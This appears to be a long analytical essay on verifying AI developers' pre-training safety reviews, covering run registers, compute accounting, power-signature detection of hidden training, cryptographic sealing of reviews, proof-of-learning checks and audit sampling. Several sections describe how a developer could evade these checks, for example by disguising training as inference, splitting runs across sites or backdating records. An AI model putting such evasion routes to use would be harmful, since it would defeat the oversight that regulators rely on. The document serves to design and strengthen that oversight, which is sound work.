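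Measurement alone did not produce compliance. The share of trials reporting on time stopped rising in July 2018, and DeVito and colleagues found no fines, although they estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion. In 2026, the regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, reported that 29.6% of trials very likely to be covered and past their deadline had no results on the register, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 data. This suggests a modest improvement, but the two analyses may have selected trials differently, and the newer figure doesn't show how many results arrived on time. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* reports that only about half of trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health from 2019 to 2022 had results on time.

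Enforcement has remained light. The FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on 30 March 2026. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary notices of non-compliance since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021.

All these percentages leave out unregistered trials. To find those, researchers need a second list kept for another purpose, such as the files of research ethics committees in medicine. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, obtained the protocols of 347 trials that committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved in 2016, and searched the registers for each trial. They could not find 20 (5.8%). Sponsors had registered another 33 only after the first patient joined.

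Most of the unregistered trials had no paper in a peer-reviewed journal. Only 2 of the 249 trials with such a paper were missing from the registers, compared with 18 of the 98 without one. An earlier study by the same group, *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern among 326 trials approved in 2012. The group could not find 4 of the 256 published trials in the registers, compared with 15 of the 70 unpublished ones.

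Comparing the 2016 registers with the journals alone would have made the registers look 99% complete. Comparing a run register with a company's released models could mislead in the same way, because abandoned experiments are the runs most likely to be missing from both. It would be better to compare the register with records kept whether or not a run succeeds, such as bills for computing time.

### Matching capacity against declared work

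Compute accounting means comparing the computing capacity a developer had with the uses it declares. The outsider doesn't need to know about any particular run to do this. The capacity of a data centre over a given period is

capacity = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that they achieve in practice. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the capacity is

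100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The next step is to add up what the developer declares. Suppose it reports a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 0.6 × 10²⁶ spent answering customers' requests, and 0.3 × 10²⁶ on smaller experiments. The total is 2.1 × 10²⁶, leaving 1.0 × 10²⁶, or about a third of the capacity, unexplained. That is enough for one hidden run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, though some chips may simply have been idle or broken. Explaining 90% of the capacity would rule out a hidden run of that size, but ruling out one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would require explaining about 97%.

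Such precision is hard to achieve because utilisation is uncertain. In this example, each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an error of 13 points is as large as a whole run at California's threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that training commonly achieves about 50%. Peak speed also depends on the number format, because many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second when they use numbers with half the precision.

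Baker and colleagues suggest working in chip-hours, which are easier to count and already the industry's standard billing unit. The example has 216 million chip-hours. The outsider works out how many the declared work should have taken if done efficiently, and treats the rest as unexplained. A declared run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 111 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 139 million at 40%. If the outsider assumes 40% and the developer has secretly reached 50%, the developer can hide 28 million chip-hours, enough for a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the outsider assumes 50% and an honest developer manages only 40%, the same 28 million chip-hours look suspicious. One remedy in the paper is to help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, although this would mean sharing valuable engineering knowledge.

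An outsider could also use physical measurements in two ways. The first is to estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, but the energy that an operation takes varies with the task, the temperature and the age of the hardware. Training software also often repeats calculations to save memory, so the outsider would have to limit how much repetition a developer can claim. The second is to check whether the power pattern of each chip-hour fits the declared task. A developer might defeat that check by compressing the declared work into fewer chip-hours while imitating its usual pattern, and researchers have not yet established how practical this is.

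Accurate accounting at one site can still miss a run that uses several sites. Suppose the developer has three data centres like the one above and leaves 11% of the capacity unexplained at each. Each gap is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below California's threshold, but together they exceed it. The outsider therefore has to add up the gaps across sites, cloud providers and consecutive quarters. This accounting can't cover chips that the outsider doesn't know about.

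Compute accounting is also of little use when a requirement covers runs based on something other than their size. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to frontier RL runs and set no FLOP threshold. An RL run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 0.3% of the capacity in the example, far less than any plausible measurement error. For such runs, an outsider has to rely on registers, job records and staff.

### Telling training apart from other work

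A developer could also declare all of its chip-hours but lie about their purpose, for example by describing a training run as customer service. Researchers are testing whether physical measurements could expose this. The most precise results come from single chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a chip for AI data centres, and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They then tried four ways to disguise training as inference. A detector prepared for disguised training, but not for the specific disguise being tested, caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

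Data centres already collect a cheaper kind of evidence, chips' own readings of their power, memory and activity. Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used more than 1,400 recordings of these readings, totalling over 100 hours, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised tasks. The operator can also falsify the readings because it controls the software that reports them. An external probe avoids that problem, but attaching one to each of 100,000 chips would be a large undertaking.

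A single meter for the whole building would be more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for a rhythm in power use that large training runs produce. The chips calculate at high power, then use less power while they exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The timing drifts as hardware warms up or slows down, so the researchers used a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a meter in continuous use would raise about three false alarms a day, so longer observation is important.

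Of the eight disguises tested, only one defeated the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same training result. If the same were true of large runs, hiding the equivalent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take 1.9 to 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is at least 60% of the 90-day capacity in the example above. This would leave a much larger gap to find through compute accounting.

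These results come entirely from simulated data centres, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector. RL may be harder to detect, because a model does inference while it generates attempts at a task, so the run may look more like serving customers than like the text-based training in the simulations.

The detector is also of limited use for counting runs because it only shows whether training is under way at a site that supposedly does none. Most of a developer's large clusters do train models, so an outsider needs to know whether the training there matches the entries on the register. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related task of checking declared work against the current that chips draw.

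### Chip logs and layered verification

Much of this research goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that a chip's built-in software should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their logs and try to match each fingerprint to a transcript. A fingerprint that matched no transcript would reveal an undeclared run.

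Under Shavit's design, a training run leaves traces on every chip it uses, so a developer would struggle to hide a large run by leaving it off a list. If a hidden run had used a tenth of the developer's chips, a random sample of 44 chips would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The sample has to be drawn from all the chips, however, so the design also requires governments to track chips from the factory onwards. By 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Many of these lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to find or upgrade them. The system therefore can't rule out hidden runs small enough to fit on these older chips. Shavit presents the proposal as a high-level design with unsolved problems.

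Baker and colleagues turned such ideas into a broader plan for verifying agreements between countries. Inspectors have to check that declared work is accurate, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A developer that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest of these checks. If inspectors would find 95% of hidden runs in known data centres but only 30% of runs in secret ones, their realistic chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30%.

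The plan has six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle carry out all these checks. The layers are largely independent, so a trick that defeats the power meters may not work against the others. Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could start with little preparation. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

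| Source of evidence | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Manufacturers' and buyers' own sales records | Tracking every advanced chip from the factory onwards |
| Cloud providers' records | Bills in chip-hours | Providers checking for a training notice before they supply chips |
| Power use | Electricity meters; detection tests on single chips and in simulation | Tamper-proof meters that identify training in working data centres |
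| Network data | Operators' own monitoring | Trusted devices that compare traffic between chips with the declared work |
| Chip logs | Security features on some chips, probably with weaknesses | Saved fingerprints of model weights that inspectors can match to transcripts |

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing the more ambitious hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. But this hardware has to withstand governments with skilled hackers, and a regulator checking a company in its own country has an easier task if it has a legal right to the company's records. Purchase invoices, cloud bills and electricity readings already exist, and falsifying all of them consistently would require help from several other companies. For the next few years, these records look like a better basis for counting runs than any of the new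 hardware.

### Estimating how many runs are missing

Two incomplete lists of training runs can be enough to estimate the total, including runs that appear on neither list. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from wildlife research. A biologist catches some fish, marks and releases them, and later makes a second catch. If 80% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about 80% of the fish in the lake.

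Suppose cloud providers' records contain 30 of the hypothetical developer's covered runs, and 24 of these are also among the 40 on its register. The register therefore includes 24 of 30, or 80%, of the runs that the providers know about. If it includes the same share of all runs, the total is

(40 × 30) ÷ 24 = 50.

Of the 46 different runs on the two lists, 16 are only on the register and six are only in the providers' records. The estimate implies about four more that are on neither list. With ten unregistered runs, the developer's true rate is between 56% and 76%, as in the first example above. The reported 70% lies within this range, but the two lists don't show that it is correct.

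The outsider can narrow the range by asking for the reviews of the six runs that only the providers recorded. If the developer can't produce any, at most four more runs, the unseen ones, could have complied, and the range for the compliance rate narrows to 56% to 64%. Identifying those six runs may be more useful than estimating the total at 50, because each is a definite omission that the developer has to explain.

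With lists this short, chance alone makes the total uncertain. A standard approximation puts the upper limit of the 95% range at about 55 runs, and the lower limit is the 46 already known. Matching mistakes also affect the estimate. Providers bill for computing time and may not know where one run ends and another begins. If the outsider fails to recognise two of the 24 shared runs because their names differ between the lists, the overlap drops to 22 and the estimate rises to about 55.

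Runs that the developer has hidden from both lists cause a more serious error. The method works only if being absent from one list makes a run no more likely to be absent from the other. A team that wanted to hide a run would leave it off the register and use the company's own chips, where no cloud provider would record it. Suppose there were 24 runs on neither list instead of four. The true total would be 70, but the figures of 40, 30 and 24 would not change, and the estimate would still be 50. If none of the 30 unregistered runs complied, the true rate would be 40%, below the supposed minimum of 56%.

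The trial registers have the same gap. Speich and colleagues found unregistered trials through requests for ethics committee approval, so their sample would also miss any trial without approval. The estimated total can also be too high, as it would be if a developer's register covered mainly its own data centres and so overlapped little with the cloud providers' records.

Capture-recapture is therefore better at finding careless omissions than deliberate ones. Compute accounting is better at catching large runs that a developer hides deliberately, because a run missing from every list still uses chips and electricity. If the known data centres have less than 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained, after a generous allowance for error, none of the 24 hidden runs can be above that threshold unless the developer also has uncounted chips.

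## Proving that a real review came before the training

An outsider who has found a training run, on the register or through its electricity use, still has to check its safety review. The developer can usually produce a document, but the outsider has to establish that it existed before the deadline, that it concerns this run rather than a similar one, and that the people who signed it really examined the risk. Cryptography can settle the date almost completely and helps match the review to the run. Other evidence is needed to judge whether the signatories really examined the risk.

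### Sealing a document

The date on a computer file proves very little, because anyone who controls the computer can change it. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, can provide better evidence. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore send the hash of a review to an outside party without revealing the review. If the outside party records when it received the hash, this timestamp shows that any file later found to give the same hash existed by then. Someone could guess the text of a very short file and check the guess by hashing it, so the developer adds a long random number to the file before calculating the hash.

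Hashes can also link a series of records. If each seal includes the one before it,

seal 2 = hash(record 2 + seal 1),

then anyone who rewrites or removes record 1 breaks every later seal.

Write-once storage accepts new entries but does not let anyone alter or delete them for a set period. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend it for transcripts of what AI agents do during training, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident. It would work equally well for records of safety reviews, but it only preserves what someone puts into it. A developer that controls the storage and its clock could fill a second account with more favorable, backdated records, so the records still need a date from an outside source.

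### A protocol for one run

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a system of sealed records for clients who pay another company to adapt a model. It contains no safety review, but a developer could add one to the first seal. Adapted to a covered run, the protocol would have five steps:

1. The team assembles the finished review and the run's configuration, meaning the starting checkpoint, data, grader, code, tools, network access and planned computation. Software hashes them together, so nobody can later attach the review to a different run.
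2. The developer sends the hash and the run's register number to an outside party, which returns a dated receipt containing a new random number.
3. The team starts the run and uses the random number in its seed, the value from which the software derives the run's random choices.
4. At intervals, the software hashes the latest checkpoint together with the previous seal, and the developer sends off the result.
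5. After training, an auditor asks for the original files, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the receipts. Only then does the auditor choose which parts of the run to examine closely, because the developer can no longer change them.

The random number in the receipt is an addition to Xia and colleagues' design. It is needed because a timestamp shows that the review existed by a certain date, but not that training had not yet started. A team could train for a month, seal a review, and claim that the run started the next day. If the run's random choices depend on a number that did not exist until the outside party received the review, the training must have come afterwards. The auditor must repeat part of the run to confirm that the team used the number. Cloud bills and electricity readings from the weeks before the receipt would provide a second check.

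If the hypothetical developer had used this protocol for its 40 runs, it could not have passed off the four late reviews as on time, because their receipts would be dated after training started. The four unreviewed runs would have no receipts. A team also could not have added a missing condition to an old review after an incident.

The four runs that departed from the approved plan are harder to catch. If a team gave its model internet access without approval, the sealed configuration could still list no access, and every hash would match. As Xia and colleagues point out, sealing prevents later edits but doesn't make the records accurate. Repeating the training calculations might not reveal the internet connection either, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as firewall logs.

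A developer could also seal two reviews of the same run, one approving it and one refusing it, and later show only the approval. To prevent this, the outside party should accept only one review per register number and require any revision to refer to the earlier version.

### Linking a model to its declared training

Comparing the hashes shows that the files haven't changed, but the auditor also needs evidence that the declared training produced the model. Baker and colleagues divide this into faithfulness (the declared work leads to the claimed result) and uniqueness (nobody could feasibly have produced such a declaration without doing the work).

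A verifier could check a training run by repeating all of it, but this takes as much computation as the original and gives a different model, because chips and their software introduce tiny variations that accumulate. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on small image-recognition models. After a single repeated training step, the result differed from the original by at most about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After a repeat of one model's entire run, with the same data order and starting parameters, the difference was about 96% of that distance.

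Their solution is to check short stretches of the training run. The developer keeps its checkpoints, settings and the order of its data. The auditor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, reruns the training steps between them, and accepts the record if the results are close enough to the later checkpoints. *SciCheck* (2026) combines spot-checks of this kind with a blueprint of the dataset, model design and procedure, which the developer posts before training. The sealed configuration in the protocol above would serve the same purpose as the blueprint.

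A run that starts from an existing model also needs a proof for that model, and so on back to a model with random weights. An auditor who checked only an RL run would miss the text-based training before it. Errors accumulate along the chain. If an honest developer's record has a 95% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has only an 86% chance of passing all three.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two checks that need less computation. One calculates the run's seed from the hashes of all its training data plus a random number. The seed fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so changing a single item later would imply a completely different run. In this design, the developer chooses the random number. If the number came from the outside party's receipt instead, the seed would tie the run to both its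 data and its date.

The other check uses the fact that language models memorize the text they were just trained on more strongly than other text. This effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. An auditor can test whether each checkpoint shows it for the data that the developer says came just before. If the developer has invented checkpoints or joined two different runs, the pattern will not hold.

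Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens and tested published models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their new checks took 1.3% as much computation as the training itself, not counting any repeated steps. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same share would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two days on the 20,000 chips in the earlier example.

The checks can miss small amounts of undeclared data, and the researchers do not claim to have covered every way of cheating. More seriously for this purpose, the method does not work for RL, where the model generates much of its own data during training and nobody can set that data in advance, so it does not help with the runs that OpenAI's September guidelines cover. Shavit had also warned that repeating a run exactly is especially difficult for some kinds of RL.

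### Recomputation, mathematical proofs and secure chips

Repeating selected steps has since become more precise. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The steps came from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, which here changed only a small set of added parameters. In a live test on a 7-billion-parameter model, a random check caught a false report of an update's size.

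They also tried checking more of the steps whose reported figures looked unusual. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. For skipped updates, which rarely looked unusual, the audit could take 38% longer than one with purely random checks. The researchers chose the number of checks using their knowledge of the tampering, so a real auditor could not count on the same savings. *OVIG* (2026) likewise has a committee's machines repeat the training between sealed checkpoints.

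Repeating steps requires the data and the model weights, which developers guard closely. Shavit suggests that the outsider hold only hashes while the full check runs on a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides trust, where repeating part of a run could verify practically all of its properties.

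A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check mathematically that a calculation was correct without seeing the private inputs, so no data has to be shared. Producing one for training is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduced this to between 17 and 31 seconds per step by covering only a small set of added parameters. At 17 seconds per step, the proofs for 10,000 steps would take about two days. Checking the proof of one step took under 8 milliseconds on a laptop.

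Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a test result instead of the training. The developer seals a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer proves what score the sealed model achieved. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, however long the training lasted. Such a proof could show whether a team kept to a condition of its approval, such as stopping if the model exceeded a certain score on a hacking test, but it can't show when training began.

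In hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement about the software it is running, which an auditor could compare with the sealed configuration. The software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected mode that keeps a computation separate from the rest of the machine. This mode slows the chip, and most measurements of the slowdown come from running finished models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 chips processed 4% to 8% less in this mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) put the loss at 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but at 30% to 40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid both work at Confidential.ai, so independent confirmation would be welcome. Part of the slowdown grows with encrypted traffic between chips, and large training runs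 produce a lot of it, so the 1% to 3% figure may not apply to training.

The bigger difficulty is that the developer may have physical control of the chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that manufacturers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack in return for speed, which leaves the cloud provider to guard the hardware. When a developer trains in its own data centre, the auditor would be relying on the developer not to tamper with the chips. *From Models to Services* (2026) adds that a customer can't verify an attestation unless the provider makes it available.

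| Method | What it can establish | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamp | The review and configuration existed by a certain date | Calculating a hash costs almost nothing |
| Repeating selected steps | The declared data and settings produced those steps | Exact results for fine-tuning at 7 to 14 billion parameters |
| Memory tests | The model learned from the declared data in the declared order | 1.3% of training computation; models up to 1 billion parameters |
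| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The declared calculation took place | 17 to 31 seconds per step for limited fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | A sealed checkpoint achieved a certain score | 131 seconds for the main operations at 13 billion parameters |
| Hardware attestation | A chip ran particular software | 1% to 8% slower for running models, if well configured |

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed scaling up proofs of training and making them resistant to cheating as unsolved problems. Later results are much better, but they come from models far smaller than the largest ones, and mostly from fine-tuning. Outside timestamps are ready now, so a developer that wanted outsiders to believe its dates could start submitting hashes for timestamping this month. Repeating a few steps of each large run could follow later.

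### Signs of a real examination

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) provides one standard for judging whether a review was a real examination. A safety case needs objectives (such as a maximum acceptable risk), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds). The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker receives it. All three should assume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Stating that the team followed company policy is not enough, because the safety case must also explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

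The scope also helps an auditor decide whether a review covers a particular run. In an illustrative example from Buhl and colleagues, a safety case expires once further training exceeds 10% of the original training computation. Under that rule, the RL run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the earlier example would need a new safety case, because it adds 37.5% to the computation of the original text-based run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

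An auditor can use the sealed files to test whether the review was real. If the review cites a test that finished after the approval, the approval can't have depended on the result. Where the rules require a dissent report, as OpenAI's do, the auditor can check whether the training team answered the objections or merely acknowledged them. If the approval came with a condition, there should be a dated record that the team met it.

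It is harder to tell from documents whether reviewers had the power to stop a run. The hypothetical developer's reviewers approved all 36 runs they considered. Every team may have prepared well, or the reviewers may have been unable to refuse. Earlier drafts of the plans would help distinguish these explanations, because they show whether reviewers' questions ever led to changes.

If an auditor decided that seven of the 28 compliant runs had only a token review, the compliance rate would fall from 70% to 52.5% (21 of 40). Another auditor might reject three or twelve, though both would agree about the dates. It is therefore better to publish the 70% as a measure of timing and matching, and to report the quality of the reviews separately.

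### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Safety cases in the AI literature mostly justify finished models shortly before release, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. The paper points out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during testing. A safety case without that history can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

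Two of the tools they recommend would be useful for checking training runs. A hazard log is a running list of possible sources of harm and what staff are doing about each. A risk owner is a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. If the developer sealed each log entry when staff made it, an auditor could see whether staff had identified a hazard before training or only after an incident.

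OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism because they call for documentation while a model is still in training. But Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of development, because the stages affect one another. Reviewing each run separately has the same weakness. If a team starts six RL runs from one base model, all six could receive sound reviews without anyone examining a problem that began in the base model. A hazard log that follows the model from run to run would reduce this risk, though nobody could tell from a compliance rate whether it had done so.

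The case for the traditional method also has limits. Feakins and colleagues' worked example covers only two hazards and draws on published research rather than a developer's own records. They also expect many quantitative methods from engineering to work poorly for AI. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that even older industries have little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics in those industries have long complained that safety cases give false assurance. Feakins and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases for AI, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

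### Questioning the people responsible

A signature doesn't show that the signer understood the document, and AI now produces much of the work that staff have to approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of the companies' new code, and proposes that independent auditors question the staff in person.

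The process has six stages. Auditors learn how the company works, follow its research, select a piece of work such as an experiment or a change in training method, examine it, respond to what they find, and periodically review the whole programme. They prepare without telling the team, then hold a meeting at short notice that lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. They must know the design, the code and the reasons for their decisions in depth, and be familiar with the results. They are not expected to explain a model's behaviour beyond what current science allows.

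The grades are pass, conditional pass and fail. After a failure, the company must pause development of the work and the release of anything that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Staff can appeal. The auditors keep their recordings and reports in tamper-proof storage.

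Bodkin and colleagues looked for evidence of declining reviewer attention in software projects at 224 organisations that publish their code. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line as in early 2024 on code with detectable AI use, and 46% as many on other code. However, regular contributors' output had risen by a median of 183%, so the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its early 2024 level even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. The figures are consistent with reviewers working as hard as before but not keeping up with the growing amount of code.

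The proposal concerns research work in general, but auditors could question the people who approved a training run in the same way. They could ask a head of research which objection in the dissent report was the most serious, and what result would have led to a refusal. Under the proposal, a team passes if at least one member can answer on each important point, so someone with a veto could understand nothing and still pass because a colleague answered. For a safety review, that rule would need to change so that everyone who can stop the run has to answer.

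Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to assess what staff understood when they approved the work. Staff must therefore disclose anything they learned later, and missing documents count against them. This is weaker evidence than a timestamp, because people can misremember or lie about when they understood something.

Comprehension audits could also become a formality if teams rehearse or if auditors without enough expertise accept fluent answers. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions should make rehearsal harder, but no developer has yet tried the method, and the proposal describes its grading criteria as immature. A written safety case is probably easier to fake than an interview, since an AI model can produce a convincing one in minutes. But an interview depends more on the interviewer's skill, and few people outside the leading developers know enough to ask good questions.

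## Sampling runs and estimating the rate

An auditor may not have time to examine every covered run, since that means reading the safety case closely, questioning the people who approved it and repeating part of the training. The auditor can instead use a random sample to check whether the developer violated the review requirement at all and to estimate how often. A modest sample will usually reveal a common violation, but even a fairly large one gives only a rough estimate of the compliance rate.

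### Finding at least one violation

Suppose that a share q of a developer's runs violate the requirement and that an auditor picks n runs at random. If the developer has a very large number of runs, each pick has a chance of 1 − q of being compliant, whatever the auditor picked before. The chance that all n comply is (1 − q)ⁿ, so

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

This is the detection probability, as long as the auditor recognises every violation in the runs examined. To reach a detection probability of P, the auditor needs

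n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − q)

runs, rounded up.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 10% of a company's work would fail their comprehension audits, which are oral examinations of research staff, 22 audits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. This matches the formula ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.9, which gives 21.9, rounded up to a whole audit. The same 90% chance would require 45 audits if 5% of the work would fail, and nine if 25% would.

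These figures are based on the assumptions that auditors select runs at random and that failures are independent. If the auditor draws runs one by one from the whole list, the formula holds even when failures are not independent, such as when one careless team is responsible for all the violations. It fails if the auditor picks two teams and examines only their runs.

The formula is slightly pessimistic for a developer with few runs, because every compliant run the auditor examines leaves fewer compliant ones among the rest. Four of the hypothetical developer's 40 runs have no review. If the auditor examines 17 runs, 23 remain, and the auditor misses the problem only if all four unreviewed runs are among those 23. The chance of that is

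(23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 9.7%,

which makes the detection probability 90.3%. With 16 runs it would be 88.4%, so 17 is the smallest sample that gives a 90% chance. In general, if D of N runs are in violation,

detection probability = 1 − C(N − D, n) ÷ C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The required sample size depends heavily on D. If the late and mismatched reviews also count as violations, D is 12 and six runs are enough. If only one run in 40 lacks a review, the auditor has to examine 36 for the same 90% chance of finding a violation, and might as well examine all 40.

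Other industries have turned such calculations into rules. US fuel regulations, in eCFR's *Attestation Engagements*, require auditors of gasoline manufacturers to examine 20 records from a population of 26 to 40, and 29 from any population of 66 or more. These sample sizes aim for 95% confidence that no more than 10% of the records are wrong. If 10% are wrong, a sample of 29 from a very large population has a 95.3% chance of including at least one wrong record, and a sample of 20 from 40 has a 94.7% chance.

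The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which enforces reliability standards for the power grid, accepts smaller samples. NERC's *ERO Sampling Handbook* (2015) sets a sample of 16 items for a population of 20 to 40. NERC calculated the handbook's 95% confidence level for the smallest population in each band. If two of 20 items are wrong, a sample of 16 has a 96.8% chance of including at least one of them, but if four of 40 are wrong, the chance is 88.4%. An auditor who used this table for 40 training runs would therefore have a weaker check than the 95% level suggests.

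### Estimating the rate from a few runs

A single violation could mean that the developer skipped one review or most of them. To estimate how many, the auditor needs the share of compliant runs in the sample and a measure of how far that share could be from the true rate. In the example, 32 of the 40 runs had a review before they started. If the auditor finds 16 such runs in a random sample of 20, the estimate for the whole register is 16/20 × 40 = 32, or 80%. Another sample of 20 could easily have contained 14 or 18 such runs.

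A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges include the true value at least 95% of the time. For a small population, the auditor can calculate one exactly by trying every possible number of violations. The usual method allows 2.5% for error in each direction. If 15 of the 40 runs were in violation, a sample of 20 would contain four or fewer of them only 2.4% of the time, so the auditor rejects 15. If 14 were in violation, this would happen 4.8% of the time, so 14 stays in the interval. The lower limit is four, the number of violations the auditor has already found. The interval is therefore 4 to 14 violations, or 26 to 36 compliant runs.

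| Runs examined | Runs that comply | 95% interval if the developer has 40 runs | 95% interval if it has a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 32.5% to 97.5% | 28% to 99% |
| 20 | 16 | 65% to 90% | 56% to 94% |
| 40 | 32 | Exactly 80% | 64% to 91% |

Five runs are nearly useless for estimating the rate, since the same result could come from a developer that reviewed a third of its runs on time or from one that missed a single deadline. Twenty runs still leave a range of 25 percentage points. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides a method that gives the smallest possible intervals on average, along with free software, but no method can narrow the range much with so few runs. An auditor can also choose a margin of error first and then calculate the confidence level, using formulas from *Hypergeometric Distribution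 Revisited* (2024).

The last column matters even when an auditor has examined all 40 runs. The 80% is then exact for that year, but a regulator may want to know whether the developer's procedures will do as well next year. For that question, the 40 runs are a sample of what the procedures produce. If the procedures stay the same and runs succeed or fail independently, the long-term rate could be anywhere from 64% to 91%. A fall from 80% one year to 70% the next, with 40 runs in each, could easily be due to chance.

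### When to examine every run

With 40 runs, each run accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the rate, and some may be among the largest training runs in the world. The auditor should do a basic check on all of them, covering whether a review exists, when the developer sealed it and whether it matches the run's configuration. If the developer sends hashes to an outside party, software can do most of this in moments. NERC examines every item in a population of fewer than ten, and the fuel rules require the same for populations of up to 19. The cut-off for training runs should be higher, perhaps around 100, because the runs are few, each is expensive and the basic check takes little effort.

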